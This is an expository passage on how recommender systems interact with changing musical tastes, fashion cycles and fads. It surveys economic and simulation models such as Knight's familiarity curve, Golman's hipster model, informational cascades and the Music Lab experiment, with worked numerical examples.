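Any test shorter than six months favours bossa nova, and any longer one favours fado. The best seven-month plan is two months of bossa nova and five of fado, for a total of 144. Knight points out that real services usually run experiments for weeks or months, while a taste for a genre takes years or decades to develop. Even a curator given the whole curve would explore too little if its engineers judged it over too short a period.

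The other kind of curator treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. It records 9 for fado and rates fado as bad, when Maya has simply not heard enough of it. Suppose her familiarity with a genre fades when she isn't listening to it, and the curator plays so much bossa nova that her familiarity with it settles at 8. She now gets 16 units a month from bossa nova. Her familiarity with fado stays at about 1, so she gets only 9 from it whenever the curator tries it. Both results match the curator's predictions every month, so it keeps playing bossa nova.

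Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator's predictions match all the results of its own behaviour and are wrong only about what would happen if it behaved differently. If it played bossa nova less often, so that her familiarity settled at 5, each month would give her 25 units. The log contains no such months, so more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake, and the curator can remain highly accurate while the listener is bored.

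Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that the mistaken curator's rate of exploration in Knight's model eventually falls to zero. Dolan also describes a pattern Knight calls straddling, in which the curator plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, switches to a poor item just long enough to confirm that it is poor, and then switches back. The curator never learns that a rest would have restored her enjoyment of the good item.

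This explains Knight's most surprising result, that a somewhat less accurate system can make listeners better off in the long run. In the example, the system ranks bossa nova above fado by 16 to 9. Small random errors in its predictions would leave that order unchanged. With larger errors, it would sometimes play fado by mistake, and Maya's familiarity with bossa nova would fade in the meantime. Two months of fado would raise her familiarity with it to 3 and its score to 21, so the system would then rank fado first despite its errors. With very large errors, the system would choose almost at random and often play music she could never enjoy.

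Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials to check the mathematics and found that the listener's long-run enjoyment rose with moderate error and fell with too much. The benefit was clearer with three or more items, because a precise system can rotate a few familiar ones indefinitely and never recommend good unfamiliar ones.

Random error is still a clumsy way to get this benefit. Maya benefits from hearing more fado and having a rest from bossa nova. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could plan for variety instead of relying on mistakes. Knight recommends that platforms judge results over longer periods, treat familiarity as a product of their own past recommendations, and explore more than any single test seems to justify.

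### How far the argument reaches real services

Knight's main historical example is hip-hop. It began at block parties in the Bronx in the 1970s, and black radio stations avoided it for years. It took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America. Knight argues that a recommender in 1978 would have tested it on disco and funk fans, measured low engagement and stopped promoting it.

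That seems likely, but the radio stations made much the same choice, and hip-hop grew anyway because people heard it at parties. The problem the model describes is most serious where a curator controls nearly all of a person's exposure. Maya also hears music in cafés, in films and at friends' houses, and the more she hears there, the less a premature test on her app can shut out.

In 2025 no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide, although at least one had done so in most years since 2012. Knight attributes this to audiences growing tired of the same material. That could be right, but weaker films or a general decline in cinema-going would also reduce ticket sales.

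Companies also know that engagement is a flawed measure. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Chen, 2026) describes tools at Netflix that estimate what would have happened without a particular title or recommender decision. It says Netflix uses them because views and clicks mix a title's quality with its placement, the recommender's behaviour and the size of the audience it reached. This removes only part of the mistake in Knight's model, because correcting for how many people saw a fado album does not correct for how few of them had ever heard fado.

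Unfamiliar material can also do well in short tests. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity* (Tuzhilin, 2026) reports a large experiment on a video service in Asia, where a recommender estimated how curious each item would make a viewer. It raised clicks, views and time spent, and the service has kept it. So a company can benefit quickly from moving people beyond what they know, provided that it picks things they already wonder about. Knight, however, worries about styles that sound unpleasant until the tenth hearing, and curiosity may not last that long.

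According to Salvador, Spotify's researchers have also tried to predict from early signals whether a listener will stay with a new podcast for two months. That is a long time for an experiment on a streaming service, but much shorter than the years over which Knight thinks tastes for genres develop.

The model contains no data from subscribers, so it can't be used to tell whether any real service is past the point where more accuracy does harm. A service that is still bad at finding what people like could improve its accuracy for years without reaching that point.

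### Listeners who adapt and listeners who resist

*The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) combines elements of both approaches. Its simulated listeners learn from each encounter with music, and the preferences they develop depend on a balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. The model uses active inference, a framework from cognitive science in which people keep predicting what they will experience and act partly to reduce their uncertainty. In the simulation, the variety of what people listen to drops abruptly once algorithmic curation passes a threshold, rather than declining gradually. Listeners with more cultural capital, meaning more knowledge and experience of music, resist this narrowing better.

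If a threshold exists, companies that test small increases in personalization one at a time might find no loss of variety until one increase crosses it. But Di Matteo and Sacco compare their simulation with only four national music scenes (Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom). These differ in many ways besides curation, so the comparison can't establish that real listeners have such a threshold or where it would be.

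The conclusion about welfare has less support. If listeners adapt to a narrow range of music, they will choose it and seem content with it, so we can't tell from their choices whether a wider range would have served them better.

All these listeners take what the system gives them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) instead model people who can notice that they are changing and click less. They write mainly about opinions but say the model also covers preferences between film genres. Each person has an innate position that keeps pulling her back. If she clicks on a recommendation, her new position is a weighted average of her innate position, her friends' positions and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out of the average.

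In an example without friends, Maya starts at 0 and the app keeps recommending music at 1. Her innate position has a weight of 0.4, her current position 0.2 and the recommendation 0.4. If she always clicks, she moves to 0.4, then to 0.48, and settles at 0.5, whereas under Dean and Morgenstern's rule she would go all the way to 1. If she then stops clicking, she falls to 0.17, then to 0.06, and soon returns to her original taste.

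A reactive user sets a limit on how far she is willing to drift. Each time she is beyond it, she lowers her chance of clicking, for example by half. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' positions are far enough from her innate position, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. The system then loses its direct influence on her, though her friends may still pass some of that influence on. She also misses things she would have enjoyed, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about staying as she was.

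It would also be hard for Maya, who would have to remember what she liked before the app started recommending bossa nova and notice how far her taste had moved. People who worry about being drawn into extreme politics may well monitor themselves this way, but few would do so over a liking for bossa nova.

### What data could tell the models apart

If Maya mildly likes a style and the app plays her more of it, both models predict that she will enjoy it more at first, either because her taste is drifting towards it or because she is learning to appreciate it. A few weeks of data on styles she already likes would therefore fit both models. Their predictions differ for heavy exposure, for styles she initially dislikes, and for what happens after a break.

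| | Dean and Morgenstern | Knight | Mollabagher and Naghizadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy exposure to a style she likes | Liking rises and levels off near the maximum | Liking rises, peaks and falls | Liking moves part of the way, unless she stops clicking |
| Exposure to a style she dislikes | Dislike deepens | Liking can grow with familiarity | Dislike softens if she clicks |
| A long break from the style | No change | Enjoyment recovers if she was tired of it | Taste returns towards where it started |

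Researchers can't tell from play logs alone why someone's listening has changed. If Maya's bossa nova listening falls in the autumn, she may be bored with it, she may be resisting the app, or she may have found something she likes better. Salvador and Dolan both mention comparing algorithmic recommendations with human curators' picks, since Knight's model predicts that people will tire faster of the algorithmic ones. That comparison would be informative if researchers assigned people to the two kinds at random, because people who seek out an editor's playlist probably want variety already.

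In a better experiment, researchers would recruit listeners who hardly know a style, including some who dislike it, and randomly assign them to hear none of it, a little, a moderate amount or a great deal over a year. They would then measure how much everyone enjoys unfamiliar, unlabelled tracks in that style, as in the jazz test, and repeat the test with new tracks after a break of several months. If the heaviest listeners enjoyed the style less than the moderate ones but recovered after the break, that would support Knight. If enjoyment rose with each increase in exposure, but people who initially disliked the style came to dislike it more, that would support Dean and Morgenstern's rule.

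The tracks should be new each time because people can tire of a song without tiring of its genre. Zajonc and Berlyne repeated individual words, pictures and patterns in short sessions, whereas Knight applies the same curve to whole styles over years. Both accounts could be partly right. Maya might be sick of one overplayed song while she continues to like bossa nova more and more.

Researchers would also have to choose the styles carefully. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) presents an economic model of people who discover their preferences by trying things, and shows that they learn more slowly when goods always come in the usual combinations. If Maya only hears fado mixed with bossa nova, neither she nor the researchers can tell which she has grown to like. Popularity bias produces such bundles, so the most useful data would come from combinations that an ordinary recommender rarely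 shows.

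## Fashion cycles: wanting to fit in and wanting to stand out

Maya could also lose interest in bossa nova without tiring of the music. Suppose she liked it partly because nobody she knew played it. Then Jonas starts playing it, and so do two colleagues and the café near her office. By spring she has moved on to fado because too many other people are listening to bossa nova.

A fashion cycle is a rise and fall in a style's popularity caused by people responding to one another's choices, not by the style getting better or worse. The same style may return later, as wide trousers do, or new styles may keep replacing old ones. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) lists skirt lengths, pop songs, first names, dog breeds and academic keywords among the documented examples. People sometimes copy others because they take popularity as a sign of quality, but most theories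 of fashion start from two other motives, wanting to fit in and wanting to stand out. A motive lasts longer than the tastes it produces, so someone can keep the same motives all her life while her tastes change every year.

### How fixed motives produce changing tastes

Karni and Schmeidler (1990) made this argument formally in *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes*. Their model has two social classes and products that differ only in a useless feature such as colour. Members of the upper class want to share a colour with each other but not with the lower class, while members of the lower class want whatever colour the upper class has. These wants never change. Generations overlap, so newcomers choose while older people are still around. Karni and Schmeidler showed that demand for each colour can rise and fall indefinitely in equilibrium, where nobody could do better by choosing differently,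 given what everyone else does.

This resembles Stigler and Becker's account of music, in which the utility function stays fixed while a person's experience changes what she enjoys. In Karni and Schmeidler's model, other people's choices do the work that experience did there:

enjoyment = U(x, who else has chosen x)

Maya's own listening record provides only half of the data required for this formula. If she drops bossa nova when her friends take it up, a system that uses only her plays will infer that she no longer likes the sound.

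A small example shows how much a recommender can miss. Suppose there are two styles, A and B, and two groups, leaders and followers. Each season the leaders choose the opposite of what the followers chose last season, and the followers copy the leaders' choice from last season. The leaders start with A and the followers with B.

| Season | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | A |
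| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | B |

Season 5 is the same as season 1, so the pattern repeats every four seasons. A recommender that offers each group its own last choice is right half the time, about the leaders in seasons 2 and 4 and about the followers in seasons 3 and 5. A recommender that applies the two rules is always right.

A longer log wouldn't help a system that works from averages, because each group chooses A exactly half the time and so seems indifferent. Comparing the groups within each season wouldn't help either, since they match in two seasons out of four. A system could do well by predicting that each group will choose the opposite of what it chose two seasons earlier. But if the followers became able to see and copy the leaders' new choice in the same season, everybody would wear A, then B, then A again. Predicting a repeat of the last choice would then be wrong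 every time, and so would predicting the opposite of the choice from two seasons earlier. Predictions based on what each group wants, and on how quickly the followers can see the leaders' choices, would still be right.

In *I love shopping.....but what am I going to buy?*, Caravaggio and Sodini (2020) study a model in which "bandwagoners" imitate the styles that prevailed in the previous period and "snobs" try to set themselves apart from them. In any such model, the result depends on who reacts to whom and how soon.

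### Paying to look different

Pesendorfer's *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1995) adds a company that profits from the cycle and can create a new design at a fixed cost. The new design has no practical advantage over the old one, but people use it to judge whom they want to meet. Everyone wants to meet "high types", who might be the wealthy, and when the price is high, only they find the design worth buying.

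The designer then lowers the price to sell to everyone else, as Pesendorfer (2004) explains in *Response to "Fashion Cycles in Economics"*. The design becomes a weaker signal with each new owner. Once enough people own it, high types will pay for a new one, and the cycle starts again.

An invented example shows how the cost of a new design affects the length of the cycle. Suppose 10,000 wealthy people own a coat, and price cuts bring in another tenth of everyone else each season. With each added tenth, each wealthy person would pay $20 more for a new design. After five seasons, half of everyone else owns the coat, and the wealthy would pay $100 each, or $1 million in total. That is just enough to cover a design that costs $1 million to create, ignoring income from later, cheaper sales. A design that costs $400,000 would pay for itself after two seasons. So cheaper design would speed up the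 cycle in this example even if people communicated no faster than before.

The cycle in Pesendorfer's model occurs only if the price starts high enough to keep most people out, the seller gains by lowering it later, and a new design is worth its cost. Pesendorfer also found equilibria with competing designers in which fashions changed less often and prices stayed higher than under a monopoly.

Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, objected that Pesendorfer's article never makes clear what it is meant to explain and that its story fails minimal tests of factual relevance. His model fits some luxury goods reasonably well, but it can't be a general theory of fashion, because first names go in and out of fashion even though nobody sells them. On a streaming service, a subscriber pays no more for an obscure song than for a hit, so a price can't show that she belongs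 to a select group. If her playlist signals anything, it is probably whom she knows or how long she spent finding the music, and a good recommender makes both less necessary. This last point is an inference, since Pesendorfer's model has no recommender.

### Conformists, rebels and who meets whom

*Custom versus Fashion* (Matsuyama, 1992) models fashion without a seller or social classes. People choose one of two actions, such as wearing red or blue, and meet in random pairs. Conformists do better when the other person has made the same choice, and nonconformists do better when the other person has chosen differently. Matsuyama found that the population may settle on a custom that the nonconformists permanently defy, or it may cycle, with the nonconformists switching first and the conformists following after a delay. The outcome depends on how many people are of each type and how often each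 type meets the other.

Whether fashions cycle can depend on whom people meet, even if their motives stay the same. Suppose all the conformists wear red and all the nonconformists wear blue. If seven in ten of a conformist's meetings are with other conformists, she sees mostly red and keeps wearing it. The nonconformists also meet mostly conformists, so they keep wearing blue. But if only four in ten of a conformist's meetings are with other conformists, she sees mostly blue and will want to switch. As more conformists switch to blue, the nonconformists start to see mostly blue too, so they switch to red, and later the conformists follow them again.

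Cao, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions*, studied a similar contest, which they call the fashion game, on a fixed network. Each person chooses between two actions. A conformist gains a point for every neighbour who makes the same choice and loses one for every neighbour who doesn't, and for a rebel the points are reversed. With one conformist and one rebel, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player will want to switch whatever the two choose.

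Most simulations of a large network of such people settled down. Cao and colleagues placed 1,681 people on a grid, with eight neighbours each, and let dissatisfied people switch. A person counted as satisfied if at least half of her neighbours were doing what she liked. With random starting choices, about 64% of people would be satisfied. By the end, 97% were satisfied on average across all the mixtures of conformists and rebels they tried, and in most cases everyone was.

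The population had trouble settling only when there were many rebels and most dissatisfied people switched at the same time. In the extreme case, everyone is a rebel and starts with the same action. If they all switch together, they still match, so they all switch back, and this goes on forever. If they switch at different times, the first to move create the variety that the others want, and the switching can stop. Having both rebels and people who want to fit in is therefore not enough to produce a fashion cycle.

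### Both motives in the same person

Most people probably want to fit in and to stand out at the same time. Golman, Bugbee and colleagues (2021), in *Hipsters and the Cool*, give every person both motives:

utility = −(distance from the average)² − λ × (number of others with exactly the same choice)

The first term penalises being unlike everyone else, and the second penalises being a copy. The number λ sets how much people care about being unique. If a choice has several aspects, such as shirt colour and trouser colour, the second term averages the number of copies across them.

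Suppose λ is 1.5 and new parents are choosing a name. "Emily" is at the average, but four families they know have used it, so it scores −6. "Emma" is one step from the average and nobody they know has used it, so it scores −1. An odd name four steps away scores −16. They choose Emma. If the next parents know four families who chose Emma, its score for them falls to −7, and an unused name two steps from the average, at −4, looks better. (This ignores any change in the average.) Emma did become popular after Emily, and Golman and colleagues point out that parents who only wanted to be different would have no reason to pick a name so similar.

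The paper looks for both motives in American given names from 1880 to 2020. Software trained on large amounts of text placed each name in a space where related names, such as Jesse and Jessie, are close together. The paper then measures each name's distance from the average name of each year. Names closer to the average tended to be more popular, with a mean correlation of −0.13 between distance and popularity. Individual names also tended to lose popularity as they moved away from the average, with a mean correlation of −0.29. As evidence that parents also want uniqueness, the paper cites the fall in the share of babies given the most popular name, from almost 4% in 1900 to less than 1% in 2000.

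The evidence for conformity is consistent but weak, since a correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in popularity within a year. The evidence for uniqueness is easier to explain without that motive, because a country with more naming traditions would spread its babies over more names even if no parent minded choosing a common one. Golman and colleagues didn't ask parents about their reasons, so the data fit both motives but don't show that parents have them.

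### Why watching only some people keeps fashion moving

If everyone in this model observes everyone else, people always stop changing styles eventually. The proof depends on influence being mutual. If Maya adopts Jonas's style, she makes him less unique by exactly as much as he makes her. If she moves closer to him, he also becomes closer to her. Because of this, Golman and colleagues can define a single score for the whole population that rises whenever anyone improves her own position. There are only finitely many ways to assign styles to people, so the score can't rise forever, and at some point nobody can gain by changing.

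The result no longer holds when people watch only some of the others and aren't always watched back. Suppose Maya watches Jonas, Jonas watches Priya and Priya watches Maya. Styles are numbered in a row, and λ is greater than 1, so each of them wants to be exactly one step from the person they watch. One of each pair must therefore have an even number and the other an odd one. If Maya is even, Jonas must be odd and Priya must be even. But Priya watches Maya, who is also even, so Priya wants to move. When she does, Jonas becomes dissatisfied, and then Maya, so at least one of them is always dissatisfied.

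Real social networks are larger and more complex than a ring of three, so Golman and colleagues simulated 25 networks of 100 people with clusters of mutual acquaintances. Depending on the network, each person could watch at most three to seven others. About 69% of runs settled within a million steps with λ at 0.5, compared with 18% at 1.5 and almost none at 5. When everyone watched everyone, all 90 test runs settled within 2,000 steps.

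One-way watching seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the work, Golman, Jain and Saraf (2019) found that 99.9% of runs never settled when links could be one-way, but 98.7% settled when every link was mutual. With one-way links, a person can upset those who watch her without noticing them, so nothing stops her from doing it again.

Constant change could be random, so Golman and colleagues checked whether changes tend to continue in the same direction, as real trends do. On fixed networks this momentum was positive but very slight. When the simulated people could also choose whom to watch, 59% of changes went in the same direction as the previous one, and within the largest connected group nearly all did after an early period. The model can therefore produce trends, but their strength depends on details of the network that nobody has measured for real fashions.

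### When the liking itself spreads

In the models so far, people want a style because of who else has it. In Acerbi and colleagues' model, people can copy both a style and one another's liking for it, and either can spread without the other. Someone might start wearing wide trousers because her friends do, without ever liking them much, or admire them for years without buying a pair.

The simplest model has one style and four kinds of people, depending on whether they have it and whether they like it. People meet at random and may copy each other. Someone who likes the style is more likely to copy a person who has it. Someone who has it without liking it is more likely to give it up after meeting someone who neither has nor likes it. The style spreads as long as more people adopt it through the first kind of meeting than drop it through the second.

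To see how this turns into a cycle, suppose that the two extra chances of copying are equal. Early on, 60% of people like wide trousers but don't have them, 10% wear them (half of these without liking them) and 30% do neither. Meetings between an admirer without a pair and a wearer make up 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%, of all meetings. Meetings between a wearer who doesn't like the trousers and someone who does neither make up only 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. The first kind is more common, so the trousers spread. Later, 10% of people wear the trousers and like them, 45% wear them without liking them, 5% are admirers without a pair and 40% do neither. The first kind of meeting has fallen to less than 3% and the second has risen to 18%, so the trousers decline.

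People's liking for a style fades because those who like it are easily influenced by others who wear it. An enthusiast who meets an indifferent wearer is likely to copy that person, and may copy their indifference too, while the indifferent wearer is less likely to copy the enthusiast. Once many people wear the style, indifference therefore spreads faster than enthusiasm.

A cycle starts only if enough people like the style to begin with; otherwise the style declines. In this model, the number of people who already have the style makes no difference, so giving away thousands of pairs of wide trousers would not make them a fashion. The one-style model doesn't explain where the liking comes from, because liking can't grow in it. To address this, Acerbi and colleagues added many competing styles and found that a liking can spread because the people who happen to have it are also the people others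 copy most.

Acerbi and colleagues compared their model with two others, using records of first names and of 154 dog breeds registered in the United States from 1926 to 2005. Names and breeds that become popular quickly also tend to lose popularity quickly. In simulations, their model reproduced this pattern, as did a status model, in which people of high status abandon whatever people of low status adopt, but random copying did not. The status model couldn't produce styles that stay popular for a long time, such as the four-in-hand tie knot, because people of high status drop a style as soon as it becomes common. The best argument for Acerbi and colleagues' model is that copying a liking can produce both short fads and lasting classics. However, the records contain only what people chose, so they can't show that anybody's liking spread in this way.

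### Testing rival theories on eight million albums

*Fashion and Art Cycles Are Driven by Counter-Dominance Signals of Elite Competition* (Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner, 2019) tests competing theories of fashion using data from Discogs, a crowdsourced catalogue of recordings. The data cover almost 8 million albums in 422 styles, from the 1950s to 2015. The most popular style changed from vocal music to rock and roll, then pop rock, soul, disco, synth-pop, house and experimental music.

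Klimek and colleagues considered three explanations for fashion cycles. In the first, an elite abandons a style when others imitate it, as in the status models. In the second, the next big style emerges at random. They favour the third, "counter-dominance", in which the leading group is happy to be imitated until outsiders challenge it with a deliberately opposite style. Punk rock is an example of a style that came from below.

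To tell these apart, they described every style by the instruments its albums used, giving more weight to rare ones. Turntables strongly suggest hip-hop, for example, while an electric guitar could belong to many styles. They compared the ten most popular styles with less popular ones, and classed the ten fastest-growing styles that were not yet at the top as "newcomers". Most comparisons covered five years.

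| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do less popular styles become more like the current top styles? | Yes |
| Are the top styles five years later more like today's newcomers than today's top styles are? | No evidence overall, some in folk |
| Are newcomers less like the top styles than randomly chosen less popular styles are? | Yes, very clearly |

The first result shows imitation. The second answer was no, but it should have been yes if elites moved to new styles and others then followed them. The third result supports counter-dominance and is hard to explain by random change. The imitation finding was less robust than the counter-dominance finding. It remained significant under other measures of similarity, but for two of them it would not have been significant under a stricter correction for running several tests.

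Klimek and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out random change still leaves explanations other than counter-dominance. New technology is an obvious one. When synthesizers and drum machines became cheap, musicians who used them would have sounded unlike the established styles even if they didn't want to oppose anyone. The researchers also infer which groups were elites from their styles' popularity, which they measure by the share of albums released. Their results therefore describe what musicians chose to make, which may differ from what listeners enjoyed.

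The two studies also seem to disagree about random copying. In Acerbi and colleagues' simulation, it makes styles rise and eventually disappear, while in Klimek and colleagues' it never produces cycles. This is probably because Acerbi's simulated people die and are replaced by newcomers with no styles, whereas in Klimek's version every past album stays available to copy, so an old hit keeps attracting imitators. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how much weight a recommender gives to old plays.

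### Boredom without any leaders

Styles might also rise and fall because people get bored at about the same time. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (Das Sarma, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2010) models the enjoyment of an item as a fixed base value minus boredom, which builds up as people use the item and fades when they stop. If people also influence one another, but only by growing fonder of what others like, the population settles on a fixed choice when nobody gets bored and cycles when people do.

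They also show that always picking the best option of the moment can work out badly. In their example, water is worth 1 and never gets boring, while soda is worth 10 but loses up to 10 through repeated use. Someone who takes soda whenever it is slightly better than water stays bored with it and averages about 1. If she alternates between the two, she averages about 3. A recommender that always shows the item with the highest current score has the same problem.

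*Modeling fashion as an emergent collective behavior of bored individuals* (2023) describes a simulation in which 200 simulated people choose colours and tire of the ones they have seen recently. The simulation has no leaders or status groups, but they still converge on trend colours, which change rapidly in short bursts between long quiet periods.

Hiding people's choices from one another would help show whether they abandon a style out of boredom or for social reasons. Listeners who are bored with disco should leave it anyway, though probably not all at once. If they are leaving because it has caught on with people they don't want to be associated with, hiding everyone's listening should keep them there. Popularity data can't distinguish the two motives, since both can produce a rise followed by a fall. Baby names are useful for separating them because most parents choose only a few, so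 they can't get bored by choosing the same name repeatedly, although they can still get tired of hearing it in the playground.

### What a feed could change

None of these studies includes a recommender, so applying them to one requires inference. A recommender can change how soon people see others' choices, whose choices they see, and how likely they are to see something already popular. Each of these factors appears in at least one of the models.

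Showing people new choices sooner should shorten the delay before they react. In the leader and follower example, the cycle took four seasons when followers copied last season's leaders and two when they could copy them at once. A feed that shows the same new style to millions of people on the same day may also make more of them react together. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, reacting together kept some populations from settling, but only when there were many rebels. In a population made up mostly of conformists, seeing new styles sooner might just help everyone agree faster.

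Fashion journalists often write that TikTok has created "microtrends", styles of clothing that come and go within weeks. This may be true, but none of the studies above tests it, because none compares people who have a ranked feed with people who don't.

Counting articles about microtrends would be a misleading way to judge whether fads have become shorter, partly because short fads used to leave little trace. Suppose that in 1985 there were 50 fads that lasted two months and 50 that lasted two years, for an average of 13 months. If the surviving record includes all of the long ones but only five of the short ones, the average appears to be 22 months. If fads last just as long today but someone posts about every one of them, the average will appear to have fallen from 22 months to 13.

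To measure whether fashion cycles are speeding up, researchers would need to track what people buy and wear, because a hashtag can peak and vanish in three weeks while wardrobes change no faster than before. They would need to define in advance when a trend starts and ends, for instance by counting it as lasting while a style's share of sales stays above half its peak. They would also need to separate the feed's effect from that of cheaper and faster manufacturing, which would shorten the cycle in the coat example even without a feed. Finally, they would have to vary the feed across whole schools or towns, because if they gave a ranked feed to randomly chosen individuals, friends without it would still see what those people wear.

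A feed can also change whom people compare themselves with. In Matsuyama's model, a population can move from a stable custom to a cycle because conformists start to meet more nonconformists, and a recommender that fills conformists' feeds with unusual dressers might have the same effect. People on feeds also often watch others who don't watch them back. Millions may follow a performer who follows none of them, and in Golman and colleagues' simulations, one-way links kept styles changing. But the performer sees likes and sales figures, so the influence isn't entirely one-way.

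Seeing more people can make fashion either less or more stable. In Golman and colleagues' simulations with a weak wish for uniqueness, networks in which people watched at most three or four others almost always settled, and those in which they watched up to seven usually didn't. But when everyone watched everyone, change always stopped. A recommender that showed people the choices of a few more others might therefore speed up fashion, while one that showed everyone all the others' choices might stop it. No one has measured where real feeds fall between the two.

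Popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to show hits too often, could prolong or shorten a fashion. If people mostly want to fit in, showing them the current hit helps it last. If many want to stand out, showing it makes it common sooner, which drives them away. Acerbi and colleagues' one-style model suggests that showing people a style won't start a fashion unless enough of them already like it or the exposure makes them like it.

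A recommender could also stop a cycle that people's motives would otherwise keep going. Suppose the leaders start in A and the followers in B, as in season 1, but the app now shows the followers only what they chose last season. The followers choose B again, so the leaders, who want to be different from them, stay in A. The recommender's predictions used to be right half the time and are now right every season. The followers still want what the leaders have and never get it, but the log records only that they choose B every time it is offered.

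## Fads: why wide adoption is weak evidence of liking

In January, Maya and half of her friends are playing sea shanties. By March, hardly any of them are. This is a fad, a rapid rise in adoption followed by rapid abandonment, whatever the cause. A fashion cycle can be just as quick or take thirty years, and is defined by people responding to one another's choices. A lasting change of taste is a change in what people enjoy. If a few weeks of shanties taught Maya to like unaccompanied singing, she would still enjoy it years later, even if she rarely played any.

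In January, a play count can't show which of these is happening. It can't even show that most listeners like shanties, because many may have started playing them only because others did.

### How a crowd can be wrong together

People may copy others because they think the others know something, even if they have no wish to fit in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when people who reason this way choose one after another. Each person sees what everyone before her chose, but not why.

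In a musical version of their model, a new song is equally likely to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. People decide in turn whether to play it, and each has a private hunch about its quality that is right 60% of the time.

1. The first person follows her hunch.
2. The second person can tell from the first one's choice what her hunch was. If his own hunch agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.
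3. If the first two people both played the song, the third plays it whatever her own hunch. The first person's hunch was certainly favourable and the second's probably was, which together outweigh one unfavourable hunch. If both skipped it, she skips it too. If they chose differently, she has learned nothing and is in the same position as the first person.

Once the third person ignores her hunch, the fourth person learns nothing new from her choice. He faces the same decision she did, so he makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, in which each person does best to follow the others regardless of what she privately knows.

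Suppose the song is in fact good. The first two people can then have four combinations of hunches.

| First hunch | Second hunch | Chance | What the two people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.36 | Both play it |
| Right | Wrong | 0.24 | Both play it (0.12) or they differ (0.12) |
| Wrong | Right | 0.24 | Both skip it (0.12) or they differ (0.12) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.16 | Both skip it |

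After two people, the chance of a correct cascade is 0.48 and the chance of a wrong one is 0.28. Otherwise, the next two people start again with the same odds. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. The crowd is right about 63% of the time, hardly better than one person acting alone. If 101 people had instead pooled their hunches and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

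More accurate hunches make wrong cascades rarer, but even if hunches were right 80% of the time, one cascade in seven would be wrong. Cascades also start quickly. When hunches are right 60% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%.

By the same arithmetic, someone who watches a million people in a row play the song should be only 63% confident that it is good, because all the evidence comes from the few people who chose before the cascade began.

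This also makes cascades fragile. A person in the cascade who has an unfavourable hunch is only 53% confident that the song is good. One unfavourable public review, no more accurate than a hunch, would make people like her skip it, however many had already played it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with the effect of a preference for conformity, which makes a habit harder to break the longer it lasts. In their model, a fad can collapse without anybody's taste changing, sometimes just because people suspect that circumstances have changed.

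The model leaves out what people learn after they press play. If listeners could see one another's private evidence as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence would reverse a mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), notes that watching others can also combine people's information efficiently. We therefore need experiments to find out how often crowds of listeners go wrong.

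### Eight parallel music charts

Outside an experiment, a song has only one history, so nobody can check whether it would become a hit a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, to a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose which songs to play, rated each one as it played, and could then download it for free.

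The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices. The rest went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. They could see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, and every count began at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the site sorted that column by download count.

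The researchers used two measures. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are spread, from 0 if every song has the same share to nearly 1 if one song has them all. Unpredictability is the average gap in a song's share between two worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another has a gap of four percentage points. Some gap would arise by chance, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the gap between the halves.

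In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues also found that songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. A random pair of worlds was more alike than a random pair of halves in fewer than 1% of comparisons in the first experiment and fewer than 0.1% in the second. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

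The most popular songs in the independent group rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, songs averaged only about 17 downloads per world, so a few early downloads could put a song well ahead.

Sorting the list made popularity more obvious and also put popular songs where people look first. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later attempts to separate these two effects. In one, Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. A version of Music Lab run in a supervised computer room found no effect of social influence. Some of what looks like imitation may therefore just be people starting at the top of the list. Because a recommender decides the order, it can produce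 the same effect without showing anyone a play count.

The outcome also depends on how songs are sorted. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) models the same market mathematically, but ranks songs by their estimated quality instead of their popularity. The modeled market becomes almost entirely predictable, and social influence helps the best songs become blockbusters.

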